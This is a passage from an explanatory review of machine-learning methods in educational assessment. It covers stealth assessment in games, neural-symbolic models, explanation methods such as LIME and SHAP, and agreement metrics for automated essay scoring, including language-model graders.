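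*Probabilities and Predictions*, a later study using the same software, followed 776 biology undergraduates through 3,599 attempts to locate a mutation in bacteria. A neural network sorted the attempts into 36 groups, and a second model described how students moved from one strategy to another. Students who looked at nearly everything solved 62% of cases, while those who picked a few relevant tests solved 85%. Most students had settled on a strategy by the fourth case, whether or not it was a good one.

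The study also compared success on the cases, adjusted for their difficulty, with course results. The correlation was 0.29 with the final exam and 0.49 with the grade for the discussion class. In individual classes, the correlation with the discussion grade ranged from −0.04 to 0.87, and differences in average ability did not explain this variation. The exam did not directly cover the discussion material, so its weak correlation is less surprising. These correlations are based on whether students solved the cases, so they provide little evidence about whether the network's groups were valid.

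### Stealth assessment

Valerie Shute of Florida State University introduced the term "stealth assessment" in about 2005. It means measuring a skill from what people do in a game or other digital task, without stopping them to take a test. The method relies on evidence-centred design, a framework that Robert Mislevy and colleagues developed for building tests. Shute and Rahimi, in *Evidence-Centered Foundations of Stealth Assessment*, describe its three parts:

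- The competency model lists the knowledge and skills to measure and how they relate to one another.
- The task model describes activities that should bring out those skills.
- The evidence model states which actions count as evidence and how much each should change the estimate of a skill.

In Physics Playground, a game Shute's team built for this purpose, players try to hit a balloon with a ball. They draw simple machines on some levels and adjust quantities such as mass and gravity on others. Physics experts divided the subject into areas such as energy and torque, and the designers listed which level tested which area. Drawing a working lever, for example, might raise the estimate of the player's understanding of torque. The estimates come from a Bayesian network, which updates probabilities much as Bayesian knowledge tracing does but also links the skills, so evidence about torque changes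 the estimate for physics as a whole.

Vendlinski and Stevens had deliberately avoided this kind of advance planning because, they argued, a template based on experts limits which solutions count as acceptable and measures beginners poorly. Shute and Rahimi argue for it. They warn that games produce huge amounts of data, and that stealth assessment becomes "opportunistic data mining" without a prior argument about what each action means. A player may fail a level because of a misconception, a lack of persistence or an inefficient strategy, and a pattern found afterwards may not distinguish between these causes.

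Planning the evidence in advance makes it easier to explain an estimate to a student or teacher, while clustering can reveal strategies the designers did not anticipate. Both approaches still need an outside check, and Shute and Moore recommend comparing the estimates with external measures of the same competency. For Physics Playground, Shute and Rahimi report statistically significant correlations between the game's estimates and scores on physics tests, including the Force Concept Inventory, a widely used test of mechanics. These correlations are evidence of validity, but a statistically significant correlation can still be too weak to support decisions about individual students.

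### DeepStealth

Writing evidence rules by hand takes experts a lot of time. DeepStealth keeps the competency and task models but replaces these rules with a neural network. Min and colleagues tested it on 182 students from four middle schools in the south-eastern United States, using 11 binary-number tasks in Engage. The main network was a long short-term memory network, a recurrent network designed to retain information over long sequences. It received the raw sequence of actions, each belonging to one of 19 types, instead of the four hand-made features. It also received five measures taken before the game: a knowledge test, a questionnaire about students' general confidence in their abilities, and three scores for their attitudes to computing.

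The network classified each student into the bottom, middle or top group on a knowledge test taken after that part of the game. The table compares its accuracy with that of a conditional random field, a statistical method for sequences that does not use a neural network.

| Information used | Neural network | Conditional random field |
|---|---|---|
| None (always choosing the largest group) | 41.8% | 41.8% |
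| Game actions only | 49.5% | 52.8% |
| Measures from before the game only | 60.5% | 56.7% |
| Both | 63.7% | 61.7% |

Most of the network's accuracy came from the test and questionnaires students completed before playing. Scores on the knowledge tests before and after play had a correlation of 0.70, so the first score was already a good predictor of the second. Adding the game log to the other inputs improved accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, or about six students. Stealth assessment is supposed to avoid interruptions such as tests and questionnaires, but without them the network did worse than the conditional random field.

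The network's overall lead of two points amounts to about four students, and it depended on the settings. Min and colleagues tried four versions of the network and reported the best. With a different setting for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, accuracy was about 57%, lower than every version of the conditional random field they tried. They chose the best settings on the same data they used to report accuracy, which tends to overstate accuracy.

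Some students played in pairs, and the researchers attached the same log to both partners. Because they split the data by student, one partner could be in the training set and the other in the test set. If partners tended to get similar scores, the test results for these students would have made the models look better than they were.

DeepStealth nevertheless has a strength that many game studies lack, which is that its network had to predict results on a test outside the game. Later projects have extended the approach, including one by Gupta and colleagues (2023) that added group chat messages to the action logs in a game about ecosystems. But as *Enhancing Stealth Assessment in Game-Based Learning Environments with Generative Zero-Shot Learning* (2022) points out, more complex models need more data, and a classroom study with a few hundred students is already a large undertaking.

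### Cheese and computational thinking

In the AutoThinking study, Hooshyar and colleagues wanted to measure computational thinking, which includes breaking a problem into steps, spotting patterns and fixing errors. They used records of 427 players in Estonia, France, South Korea, Taiwan and South Africa on the game's third level. Each record had nine features: four counts of the icons a player used (arrows, loops, conditionals and functions), two counts of debugging and simulation, and three counts of small cheeses, big cheeses and collisions with walls. The target also came from the game. It was the player's final score, divided into high (364 players) and low (63).

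In the training data, the number of small cheeses had a correlation of 0.887 with the label. The researchers call this correlation spurious because a player can collect plenty of cheese using only arrows, without loops or conditionals. A network trained on such data can predict the score well without measuring the skill.

The plain network seems to have done this. An analysis with LIME, which approximates how a network reaches its predictions and can itself mislead, indicates that the network relied heavily on small cheeses and ignored loops and functions. It predicted "high" with near certainty for three players with low scores, who had collected 61, 67 and 70 small cheeses.

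### Building rules into a network

The researchers instead used a neural-symbolic model, which starts from rules that people have written. Their method, called KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural network), dates from the 1990s.

1. Experts write the rules. Here, a high score requires computational thinking concepts and skills. The concepts require conditionals and loops, and the skills require debugging, simulation and functions.
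2. The program creates a unit for each conclusion and gives it strong links to its conditions. It also sets a threshold so that the unit switches on only when all the conditions hold. If a unit has two conditions with weights of 4 and a threshold of 6, one condition gives 4, which is too little, and both give 8.
3. The program adds the inputs that the rules leave out, such as cheese and arrows, along with some extra units. It connects them with weights close to zero.
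4. Ordinary training then adjusts all the weights to fit the players' records. It can strengthen a rule, weaken it or work around it.
5. Finally, the program translates the trained weights back into rules that people can read.

The method starts training from expert knowledge, but it does not force the trained network to obey the experts' rules. For example, the rules extracted from the trained AutoThinking network show that it predicts a high score when a weighted total exceeds 4.64. The concepts unit contributes 0.83 and the skills unit 2.00, so the two together cannot reach the threshold. Three of the extra units contribute 2.42, 2.42 and 1.77, and each has its largest weight on big cheese. If every unit is either fully on or fully off, these three can produce a "high" prediction with no contribution from concepts or skills.

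Even the skills unit takes small cheese as an input. If the network received raw counts, 42 small cheeses alone would activate the unit, and the average player collected 63. Hooshyar and colleagues interpret the extracted rules as evidence that the network properly takes account of concepts and skills. The network does give them weight, but the rules also allow a player to get a high prediction by collecting cheese. The comparison with the plain network is also uneven, because the researchers examined the plain network with LIME and this one by extracting rules.

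### A margin of one player

The neural-symbolic network correctly classified 84.71% of the players in the test data, compared with 83.53% for the plain network. It also identified 81% of the low performers, compared with 75% for the plain network. The researchers also tried balancing the training data with artificial records, generated either by SMOTE, which blends similar existing records, or by an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input.

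The accuracy and low-performer figures for all four networks are consistent with a test set of 85 players, a fifth of the total, of whom 16 were low performers. The percentages convert to the following numbers of players.

| Method | Players classified correctly (of 85) | Low performers found (of 16) | High performers wrongly labelled low (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 71 | 12 | 10 |
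| Plain network with SMOTE | 70 | 11 | 10 |
| Plain network with autoencoder | 71 | 11 | 9 |
| Neural-symbolic network | 72 | 13 | 10 |
| Always predicting "high" | 69 | 0 | 0 |

The neural-symbolic network classified only one more player correctly than the plain network, and that player accounts for its gains in both accuracy and recall. Because there were only 16 low performers, the 95% confidence intervals for recall are wide, at about 57% to 93% for the neural-symbolic network and about 51% to 90% for the plain one. A different random split of the same 427 players could easily have reversed their ranking.

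A study would need at least 120 low performers in its test set to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and several hundred if the two networks often disagreed about individual players. If low performers were as common as in this study, a test set with 120 of them would have about 800 players. The result is compatible with the rules having a useful benefit, no benefit or some harm.

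Hooshyar and colleagues attribute the better result to the network's knowledge of causal relationships, which they expect to help when new data differ from the training data. The correlation between small cheese and the label was lower in the test data, at 0.632, but such a small test set would show some difference by chance. Training on four countries and testing on the fifth would check the claim more directly.

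### What the game score measures

Cheese predicts the score well because collecting it is one of the main aims of the game, but it is a poor sign of computational thinking. The score itself probably reflects some computational thinking, because the game awards extra points for solutions that use it, but the study's own figures suggest that it reflects only a little. In the training data, the label's correlation was 0.16 with loops, 0.11 with conditionals, 0.07 with debugging and 0.01 with functions. Its correlation with arrows, the most basic way to move, was 0.32.

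At least a fifth of the players must have counted as high performers without using a function, although the experts' rules treat functions as part of the skill. Players used functions 0.6 times each on average, so at least a third used none, yet 85% of all players had a high score.

The network's practical value is also unclear. Its inputs are totals for the whole level, so by the time it can make a prediction, the game has already calculated the score. A prediction from the first few minutes could help a struggling player, but the study did not test that. In a later paper, *Towards responsible AI for education*, Hooshyar, Šír and colleagues (2025) criticise analysing data that unfold over time with models that ignore the order of events. Their criticism also applies to the AutoThinking network.

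More recent work has not yet settled these questions. *Bridging in-game behaviors and learning outcomes*, a dissertation under embargo until August 2026, contains three studies on designing and validating stealth assessment in Mission HydroSci, a 3D game. Shute and Rahimi expect generative AI to help score open-ended work such as written explanations and designs, with evidence-centred design still defining what the scores should mean. Games could then use more kinds of evidence, but the scores would need the same outside checks.

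More players would narrow the uncertainty in a study like AutoThinking, but the game score would still not be a measure of computational thinking. If the neural-symbolic network did measure the underlying skill rather than cheese collection, it might predict the score less accurately than the plain network, which would have counted as a failure in the study. A fairer test would give the players a separate assessment of computational thinking. The most informative players would be those who collected nearly all the cheese using only arrows, because a network that measures the skill should rate them low despite their high game scores.

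## Tests of whether a model's reasons can be understood

The AutoThinking researchers had to examine how their plain network reached its predictions to find out that it relied on cheese. Education researchers have long disagreed about how far anyone can do this. In 2013 they argued over *Predicting general academic performance and identifying the differential contribution of participating variables* (Musso, Kyndt and colleagues, 2013), which used neural networks to predict, a year ahead, whether university students would finish their first year in the top, middle or bottom third. The networks predicted this very accurately from measures of attention, working memory and learning strategies, along with demographic details.

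### Prediction and understanding

Edelsbrunner and Schneider (2013), in *Modelling for Prediction vs. Modelling for Understanding*, called this an impressive success but doubted that it would help build theories of learning. With a regression or a structural equation model, researchers state in advance which variables should affect which, and the data can prove them wrong. A network's weights come from training alone, so none corresponds to a claim in a theory. Musso's team had listed the importance of each predictor, but this doesn't show how the predictors combine. For example, working memory might matter only for students with poor learning strategies.

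Edelsbrunner and Schneider imagine a student with satisfactory grades who cannot go to college because a network predicts poor results. The staff could not tell the student how the network combined the predictors or what would cause the predicted decline.

The original team replied in *Modelling for understanding AND for prediction/classification* (Cascallar, Musso and colleagues, 2015). They called the "black box" objection outdated, and noted that a paper the critics had cited for the phrase showed how to translate such networks into readable rules. Researchers can also calculate confidence intervals for a network, or leave out one predictor and see how much the error grows. Their best argument is that a simple model can be easy to read and still wrong. Many factors interact in learning, and leaving out a relevant one can greatly change the apparent importance of the rest. They called the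 choice between understanding and prediction a "false dichotomy", and the rejected student a contrived example.

Some of their evidence also supports the critics. They cite a comparison of nine methods for measuring the importance of a network's inputs. The comparison used simulated data so that the right answer was known, and some methods recovered it much better than others. With real students nobody knows the right answer, so a researcher who picks a poor method may not notice.

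### LIME and SHAP

Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, explain a prediction after the network has made it. They need only the network's inputs and outputs, so they work on almost any model. LIME takes five steps to explain a prediction about one student.

1. It creates artificial students by slightly changing the values in the real student's record.
2. It runs the network on each of them.
3. It gives more weight to the artificial students who are most like the real one.
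4. It fits a simple model, such as a linear regression, to the network's predictions for them.
5. It presents the simple model's weights as the explanation, by default for no more than ten features.

SHAP adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a network gives a student a 50% chance of passing before it has any information about her. Her quiz record alone would raise this to 70%, her video record alone to 60%, and both together to 90%. The quiz record adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 25. The video record adds 10 or 20, so its share is 15. The two shares add up to the full 40-point rise. Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the shares from a sample of them. They fill in missing information with values from other students' records.

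LIME and SHAP can weight the same feature differently without either being wrong. If a student has attempted nearly every quiz, one more or one fewer may hardly change the prediction, so LIME gives quizzes a low weight. SHAP may still give them a large share of the credit, because she has attempted far more quizzes than a typical student.

### Five explanations of one network

*Evaluating the Explainers* (Swamy, Radmehr and colleagues, 2022) compared five explanation methods on networks that predicted who would pass five online courses from a Swiss university. The methods were LIME, two versions of SHAP, and two counterfactual methods, which are based on how changes to a student's record would affect the prediction. The networks used 42 weekly measures of behaviour, such as time spent on problems, and their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy for passing and failing students)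 was above 90%. The researchers explained the predictions for 100 students per course, half of whom had passed.

The explanations depended more on the method than on the course, and they clustered by method when the researchers plotted them by similarity. In a signal-processing course, LIME gave weight only to behaviour in the second half, while CEM, a counterfactual method, also picked out the first week. The five methods' top-five lists contained 13 different features in total. Full agreement would have produced five, and no overlap 25. LIME differed most from the others, partly because it selects few features.

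Because these differences do not show which method is right, the researchers tested the methods by predicting students' marks on single assignments in the signal-processing course, whose instructor had mapped which weeks built on which. For the week 5 assignment, LIME, SHAP and CEM all gave some weight to work in week 4, which covered material students needed. For week 9, LIME missed the two earlier weeks that mattered, and the other two methods gave them only modest weight. The test is not conclusive, because the network may have predicted the marks without using those weeks.

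### What university teachers trusted

A follow-up study, *Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2022), compared LIME and SHAP on nine courses and again found little agreement. Sometimes even the direction of a feature's effect differed. In two courses, for example, SHAP treated attempting many different quiz problems as a sign of failure, while LIME treated it as neutral or a sign of success.

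The researchers then interviewed 21 university teachers of technical subjects. Each teacher saw three unlabelled explanations for each of two courses and chose the one they trusted most. The researchers had deliberately made one of the three wrong by switching some signs of passing into signs of failing. The published percentages convert to these numbers of teachers.

| Course | SHAP | LIME | Deliberately wrong |
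|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, partly in class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, fully online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The teachers chose the wrong explanation 12 times out of 42, when about 14 would be expected by chance. Only three of the 21 teachers trusted the same method for both courses, fewer than the seven expected by chance. Swamy and colleagues suggest that teachers trusted whatever matched their existing beliefs. That may be partly right, but the features a teacher had picked beforehand matched the trusted explanation only about a quarter of the time.

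Eighteen teachers could still suggest an improvement to a course, such as spreading problems more evenly. This is weak evidence that the explanations were useful, because experienced teachers could probably have made similar suggestions without them, and the study did not test whether the suggestions worked.

### When a student asks why

Suppose an online course warns a student that she is likely to fail, and she asks why. The software might point to her first week or to her last few weeks, depending on which explanation method its developers chose, even though the network and her record are the same. Swamy and colleagues warn that an inaccurate explanation can make a wrong prediction more harmful by giving students and teachers misplaced confidence in that prediction.

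The developers could run several methods and report only the reasons the methods have in common. That would make the results somewhat less arbitrary, but agreement would not prove that the reasons are correct. The two versions of SHAP, for example, agreed closely because they do nearly the same calculation.

A counterfactual is easier to check. For example, a school might tell a student that the network would have predicted a pass if she had attempted six more quizzes. Anyone with access to the network can enter the changed record and see whether the prediction changes. But this does not show that doing six more quizzes would help her pass, and many other changes might have the same effect on the prediction. A school with a legal duty to explain a decision should make clear which kind of answer it is giving.

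### A network made of checklists

Another approach is to build a network whose workings people can read directly. Pinto and Paquette think it may be unwise, and sometimes unethical, to use deep networks for high-stakes educational tasks until researchers have dealt with the networks' risks and opacity. In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (2025), they built a readable network to detect "gaming the system", which means getting through exercises by guessing or extracting answers from hints.

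The data came from 59 students who used an algebra tutor for a school year. An expert had labelled 10,397 short sequences of their actions and classed 6.8% of them as gaming. The network learns patterns covering three actions in a row. Each pattern has a weight for every feature of each action, such as whether the student asked for help or repeated an earlier answer.

Training adds a penalty of |w² − w| for each weight w. This penalty is zero only when w is 0 or 1, so each pattern turns into a checklist of conditions. Other penalties discourage long checklists and impossible combinations. The network flags a sequence if it meets every condition on at least one checklist, so a teacher can see exactly which conditions triggered the flag.

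The finished network had 132 checklists. Its kappa on test data was 0.319. Kappa measures agreement with the expert's labels beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. An older model with 13 patterns written with an expert's help scored 0.330, and an earlier machine-learning model scored 0.218. A hybrid that used features based on the expert's reasoning scored highest, at 0.376. About two-thirds of the sequences the new network flagged were not gaming, according to the expert's labels.

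The network did not learn any of the expert's patterns. Its checklists had 12 conditions on average, compared with about five for the expert's. It is fairly easy to explain why the network flagged a student, but to explain why it did not, someone would have to show that the student met none of the 132 checklists. The network's kappa was much higher on its training data, at 0.541, so some of the checklists may describe quirks of those records rather than gaming in general.

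In *Intrinsically Interpretable Artificial Neural Networks for Learner Modeling*, Pinto, Paquette and Bosch (2024) planned to test the readability of a neural network on about 100 people. Participants would see some of the network's patterns and do two tasks, five times each. They would predict whether the network would flag a sequence (forward simulation) and choose the one change that would reverse its decision (counterfactual simulation). The number of patterns would vary, to see whether people made more mistakes with longer lists. Pinto and Paquette had not yet run the test when they published the network.

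The questionnaire in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) replaces the names of the features with codes from v01 to v24. The paper acknowledges that people could answer correctly without understanding what the network is for. A good score would show that they can match the patterns, but not that a teacher would find the reasons sensible.

### Mastery rules in knowledge tracing

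In *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to deep knowledge tracing. Their model, Responsible-DKT, adds two rules to a recurrent network. Two right answers in a row on the same skill or question count as evidence of mastery, and three wrong answers as evidence against it. The model learns each rule's weight during training, so the rules influence its predictions but don't determine them. It also uses an average of the student's earlier records on the same skill or question.

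The researchers tested it on one mathematics data set, with 21,471 answers from 167 Estonian sixth-graders. They compared it with two models they built themselves, a version without the rules and an ordinary DKT. The ranges in the table cover different limits on the length of a student's history, from 10 answers to nearly the full record.

| Share of training data used | AUC, Responsible-DKT | AUC, version without rules | AUC, ordinary DKT |
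|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80–0.88 | 0.56–0.77 | 0.73–0.76 |
| 50% | 0.86–0.90 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.75–0.78 |
| 100% | 0.86–0.89 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.75–0.80 |

These are large gains, especially with so little training data, but the test set had only 30 students. The two mastery rules may not be the main cause of the gains. The paper counts the average of earlier records as a rule, so the version without rules apparently lacked that average too. The average was active more often and more strongly than either mastery rule. Removing one component at a time would show which ones helped. A comparison with performance factors analysis would also be useful, because it too relies on a student's past results on each skill.

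Responsible-DKT also has a weakness that its AUC does not reflect. With 10% of the training data and histories of 10 answers, it identified only 18% of the low results, while ordinary DKT identified 47%. With the same training data and the longest histories, Responsible-DKT identified 53% and ordinary DKT identified 34%.

The rules were meant to stop estimates from moving the wrong way, such as rising after a wrong answer. Responsible-DKT's estimates still did so in 36% to 41% of updates, a modest improvement on the 43% to 48% for the other two models. Its estimates also changed more from one attempt to the next, by an average of 0.17 to 0.18, compared with 0.09 to 0.14 for the others.

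Hooshyar and colleagues describe the model as interpretable because a diagram can show the rules and inputs behind each prediction. Their example uses a simplified version that represents each skill or question with one number. The tested model uses 16 numbers for each, and also has two recurrent layers that are no easier to interpret than those in ordinary DKT.

One of their examples shows the difficulty. The model predicted that a student would get the next question wrong, but someone who asked for the reason would have seen mostly evidence against that prediction, because most of the earlier answers in the explanation pushed towards predicting a right answer. The student then answered correctly.

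### Readable, faithful and useful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, but it can be readable without being faithful. The deliberately wrong explanations in the interviews were clear enough for teachers to prefer them. Pinto and Paquette's checklists are faithful by design, because the network uses nothing else to make its decisions, but people may struggle to follow 132 of them.

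Even a readable and faithful explanation may not improve anyone's decisions. A teacher could understand why the network flagged a student and still wrongly accuse her of gaming. The explanation would help only if it let the teacher recognise false alarms. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study of explanations in general, treats being able to predict a model's output as a minimum requirement and notes that this ability does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

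A direct test would give some teachers predictions with explanations and others the same predictions without them, then compare how often each group overruled wrong predictions and how well their students did. Neither the interviews nor the papers on the two new networks included that comparison.

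## Comparisons of machine scores with human scores

Unlike algebra exercises, essays have no answer key, so researchers usually judge a scoring engine by comparing its marks with those of trained people. The result depends on how they measure agreement and how reliable the human marks are.

### How scoring engines work

The oldest kind of scoring engine counts features of a text and uses regression to combine the counts into a score. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues built one for Estonian essays (*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, 2026).

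1. Language software measured 108 features of each essay, such as missing punctuation marks, the variety of the vocabulary and the number of paragraphs.
2. For each marking criterion, the researchers chose the relevant features, dropped near-duplicates and kept those that best predicted the human scores.
3. A regression found the weights that brought the predictions closest to those scores.
4. To score a new essay, the program measures the same features and applies the weights.

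A simple punctuation formula might be 2.8 − 60 × (missing punctuation marks per word). A 300-word essay with six missing commas would then get 2.8 − 60 × 0.02 = 1.6 out of 3. It is easy to see why the essay lost points, but the engine's score leaves out anything its designers did not measure, and whether an argument makes sense is hard to measure by counting.

In 2016 Kaveh Taghipour and Hwee Tou Ng replaced hand-built features with a neural network trained on scored essays. The network turns each word into a list of numbers, and training adjusts these lists so that words with similar effects on the score get similar numbers. A recurrent layer processes the lists in order. The network then averages the layer's outputs over the whole essay and converts the average into a score.

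Later engines start from an encoder such as BERT, a network already trained on large amounts of ordinary text to fill in missing words. Developers then train it further on scored essays. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* that the first attempts with BERT were disappointing. Results improved when developers trained the network to rank essays as well as predict their scores. Some developers have also brought back hand-built features and combined them with the encoder's output.

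A large language model can score essays without being trained on scored examples. Karjus and colleagues gave each model the exam task, the pupil's school year, one criterion from the official rubric (marking guide) and a description of what earns 3, 2, 1 or 0 points. They asked for the reasoning first and then the score. They submitted every essay nine times, once per criterion, and added up the scores. Marking 781 essays this way with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost about $20.

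If the rubric changes, an exam agency that scores with a language model only has to edit the prompt, while older scoring engines need a new set of human scores for training. The agency still needs human scores to check the model's results. The model's written reasons can't replace them, because they may not reflect how it arrived at a score.

### What QWK rewards

Most studies of essay scoring report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It compares the disagreement between two sets of scores with the disagreement that chance would produce:

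QWK = 1 − [Σ w(i,j) O(i,j)] / [Σ w(i,j) E(i,j)]

Here O(i,j) is the number of essays with human score i and machine score j. The number expected by chance, E(i,j), is the number of essays with human score i times the number with machine score j, divided by the total number of essays. The weight w(i,j) is (i − j)² / (k − 1)², where k is the number of possible scores. An error of two points therefore counts four times as much as an error of one. The divisor (k − 1)² cancels, so the example below omits it.

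Suppose people score 100 essays from 1 to 3, and the machine moves half the ones and half the threes to two.

| Human score | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 | Machine gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 10 | 80 | 10 | 100 |

The human and machine scores differ by one point on 20 essays, so the top sum is 20. For the bottom sum, we would expect 20 × 10 / 100 = 2 essays to have a human score of 1 and a machine score of 3 by chance. Each counts 4, so together they add 8. The other combinations bring the sum to 60. QWK is therefore 1 − 20/60, or about 0.67.

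Exact agreement is 80%, and the average score is 2 for both the human scorers and the machine. Yet the machine gave the wrong score to half of the weakest essays and half of the strongest. A school that used the machine's scores to find the 20 pupils who need help with writing would miss ten of them.

Another machine might leave the ones and threes unchanged but score ten of the twos as ones and ten as threes. Exact agreement is again 80%, but QWK is 0.80. The bottom sum equals the number of essays multiplied by the total of three terms: the variance of the human scores, the variance of the machine scores and the squared difference between the two averages. More spread in the machine's scores increases the disagreement expected by chance, so the same 20 errors reduce QWK by less.

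QWK also rises when the students vary more in ability. An engine can have a high QWK on an exam taken by both beginners and experts, and a much lower one in a class of similar students, even when its errors are the same size. Applying one minimum QWK to every exam is therefore risky, though testing organisations do set such thresholds.

### Human error and the true score

Human markers often disagree. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two people score each essay, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30%. Karjus and colleagues report that 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third marker in 2024. Of the 96 students who appealed that year, 60% got a higher score, although students with good grounds were probably more likely to appeal.

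Human markers' errors limit how well any machine can agree with them. Suppose each marker gives the right mark 80% of the time and their errors are independent. A machine that always gave the right mark would agree with a marker on only 80% of essays. Two markers would agree on 64%, plus the few essays on which they made the same mistake. A machine can therefore agree with a marker more often than a second marker does, even if it judges writing no better than a careful panel.

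Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) tries to remove the effect of human error. It compares the machine with the "true score", meaning the average an essay would get from an unlimited number of similar markers:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared gap between machine score and true score) / (variance of the true scores)

Nobody can observe true scores, but researchers can estimate both quantities if two people score some of the essays independently.

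1. Suppose the mean squared difference between the two people's scores is 1.0. Each person contributes half of it, so the error variance for one marker is 0.5.
2. If one marker's scores have a variance of 1.5, the true scores have a variance of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0.
3. If the mean squared gap between the machine and one marker is 0.7, the gap between the machine and the true score is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.
4. PRMSE is 1 − 0.2/1.0 = 0.80. Without the correction, the result would be 1 − 0.7/1.5, or 0.53.

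Spreading out a machine's scores doesn't in itself raise its PRMSE. If the human scores in the QWK example were true scores, both machines would have a PRMSE of 0.50. But PRMSE is still an average, so it could hide a failure on the best essays. It also depends on the markers' errors being independent, so it overstates the accuracy of a machine that copies a bias the markers share.

### French certificates

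The study by Wilkens and colleagues shows that an average can mask large differences. It used essays from the Test de connaissance du français, which people take for purposes such as French citizenship or immigration to Canada. The test places candidates on the six-level European scale, from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most proficient. The researchers trained eight models on 27,683 essays and tested each on essays left out of its training. All eight used CamemBERT, a French language model related to BERT, and seven also used linguistic features.

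Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.88 or 0.89 for every model, but exact agreement with the reference level was only 54% to 60%. Nearly all the errors were one level out, and such errors hardly affect QWK on a six-level scale. With this spread of essays across the levels, a machine that put 44% of them one level too high or too low could still have a QWK of about 0.90. A one-level error may decide the application of a candidate who needs a particular level.

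The best model combined CamemBERT's probabilities for each level with 48 linguistic features. It tended to overrate essays at B2 and below and underrate those above it. It put about 56% of the C2 essays at C1 and only about 40% at C2.

The human scores may have caused some of these errors. The two raters gave the same level to only 51% of the essays, with a QWK of 0.83. The researchers therefore tested the models on 961 essays that between nine and 55 people had rated. On these essays, the best model matched the reference level 67% of the time, with a QWK of 0.92. Two raters picked at random for each essay matched that level 59% and 65% of the time, even though their ratings had helped to set it.

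The model also did much better on C2 essays, where its F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.68. F1 combines the share of C2 essays the model found with the share of its C2 labels that were right. Wilkens and colleagues suggest that raters find C2 hard to judge consistently, partly because the official description of the level is vague. But results got worse at A1 and A2, and the new collection had a different mix of levels, which can itself change F1. The first set of scores probably made the model look worse at C2 than it was, but the model was still wrong on a third of all essays when compared with the better reference.

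### School-leaving essays in Estonia

Karjus and colleagues tested language models on essays that 781 pupils in grade 9 and 764 in grade 12 wrote for a national trial exam in spring 2024. Two people had scored each essay on nine criteria worth up to three points each. The table compares the models' total scores, out of 27, with the average of the two human totals.

| Grade and model | Average difference from human score | Average size of error | Totals within the human range |
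|---|---|---|---|
| 9, Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| 9, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| 9, GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| 9, GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| 9, o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| 12, Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| 12, GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |
| 12, GPT-4.1, stricter prompt | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |

Only 36% to 68% of the models' totals fell within the human range, according to the researchers' own figures, yet they conclude that the models always stayed within it. The range is also generous, because its lower end is the sum of the lower human scores on each criterion and its upper end is the sum of the higher ones. If one person gives 2 and 1 on two criteria and the other gives 1 and 2, both totals are 3, but the range runs from 2 to 4.

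The scores from o4-mini matched the human scores on average, but a typical essay's score was still off by 2.7 points. GPT-4.1 gave much more generous scores to older pupils than to younger ones, and telling it to be stricter hardly helped. An exam agency could subtract the average difference from a model's scores, but it would have to measure that difference separately for each exam.

On the five criteria for language and formatting, the older feature-based method did as well as the language models or better. Learning from these markers' scores gave it an advantage, as did being able to predict fractions of a point when the language models had to choose whole numbers. Still, its clear lead on punctuation and spelling suggests that a specialised correction tool finds such errors better than these language models did. The language models are all old now, so the exact figures are weak evidence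 of how current models would perform.

### One overall mark or several

A single overall mark can hide disagreement about particular skills. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compares overall (holistic) scoring with separate (analytic) scores for skills such as grammar and organisation. It covers Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The essays came from three public collections: 24,728 essays by American school students, 6,482 by learners of English, with six separate scores per essay, and 8,487 by other learners of English, with three scores per essay.

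The middle-sized Llama model did best on all three. Its QWK was 0.60 for the overall mark on the American essays when the prompt included the full rubric. On the collection with six scores, its average QWK was 0.32 when the prompt only named the skills and 0.24 when it included the full rubric. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several skills at once interfere with one another. Karjus and colleagues avoided this possible problem by asking about one criterion at a time.

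The model agreed least with human scorers on grammar, with a QWK of 0.20. It scored grammar about one point too low on a scale from 1 to 5 and matched the human score exactly on only 7% of essays. Kucia and colleagues recommend measuring this kind of bias on a small set of human-scored essays and then correcting for it. By the QWK formula, adding 1.04 points to every grammar score would raise QWK to roughly 0.5, ignoring rounding and the limits of the scale. Adding a constant cannot correct the remaining disagreement, which is about which essays have better grammar.

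They also report that five essays were often enough to detect the bias. But the grammar errors varied so much that an agency would need about 150 essays to measure their average to within a tenth of a point.

The model's scores were less spread out than the human scores for nearly every skill. On the American essays, length correlated more strongly with the human scores (0.71) than with the model's (0.47). Kucia and colleagues take this as a sign that the model followed the rubric more closely, but longer essays may really have been better, in which case the model's scores failed to reflect some of the difference in quality. Among the learners with six scores, however, length correlated more strongly with the model's scores (0.33) than with the human scores (0.18).

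### University essays

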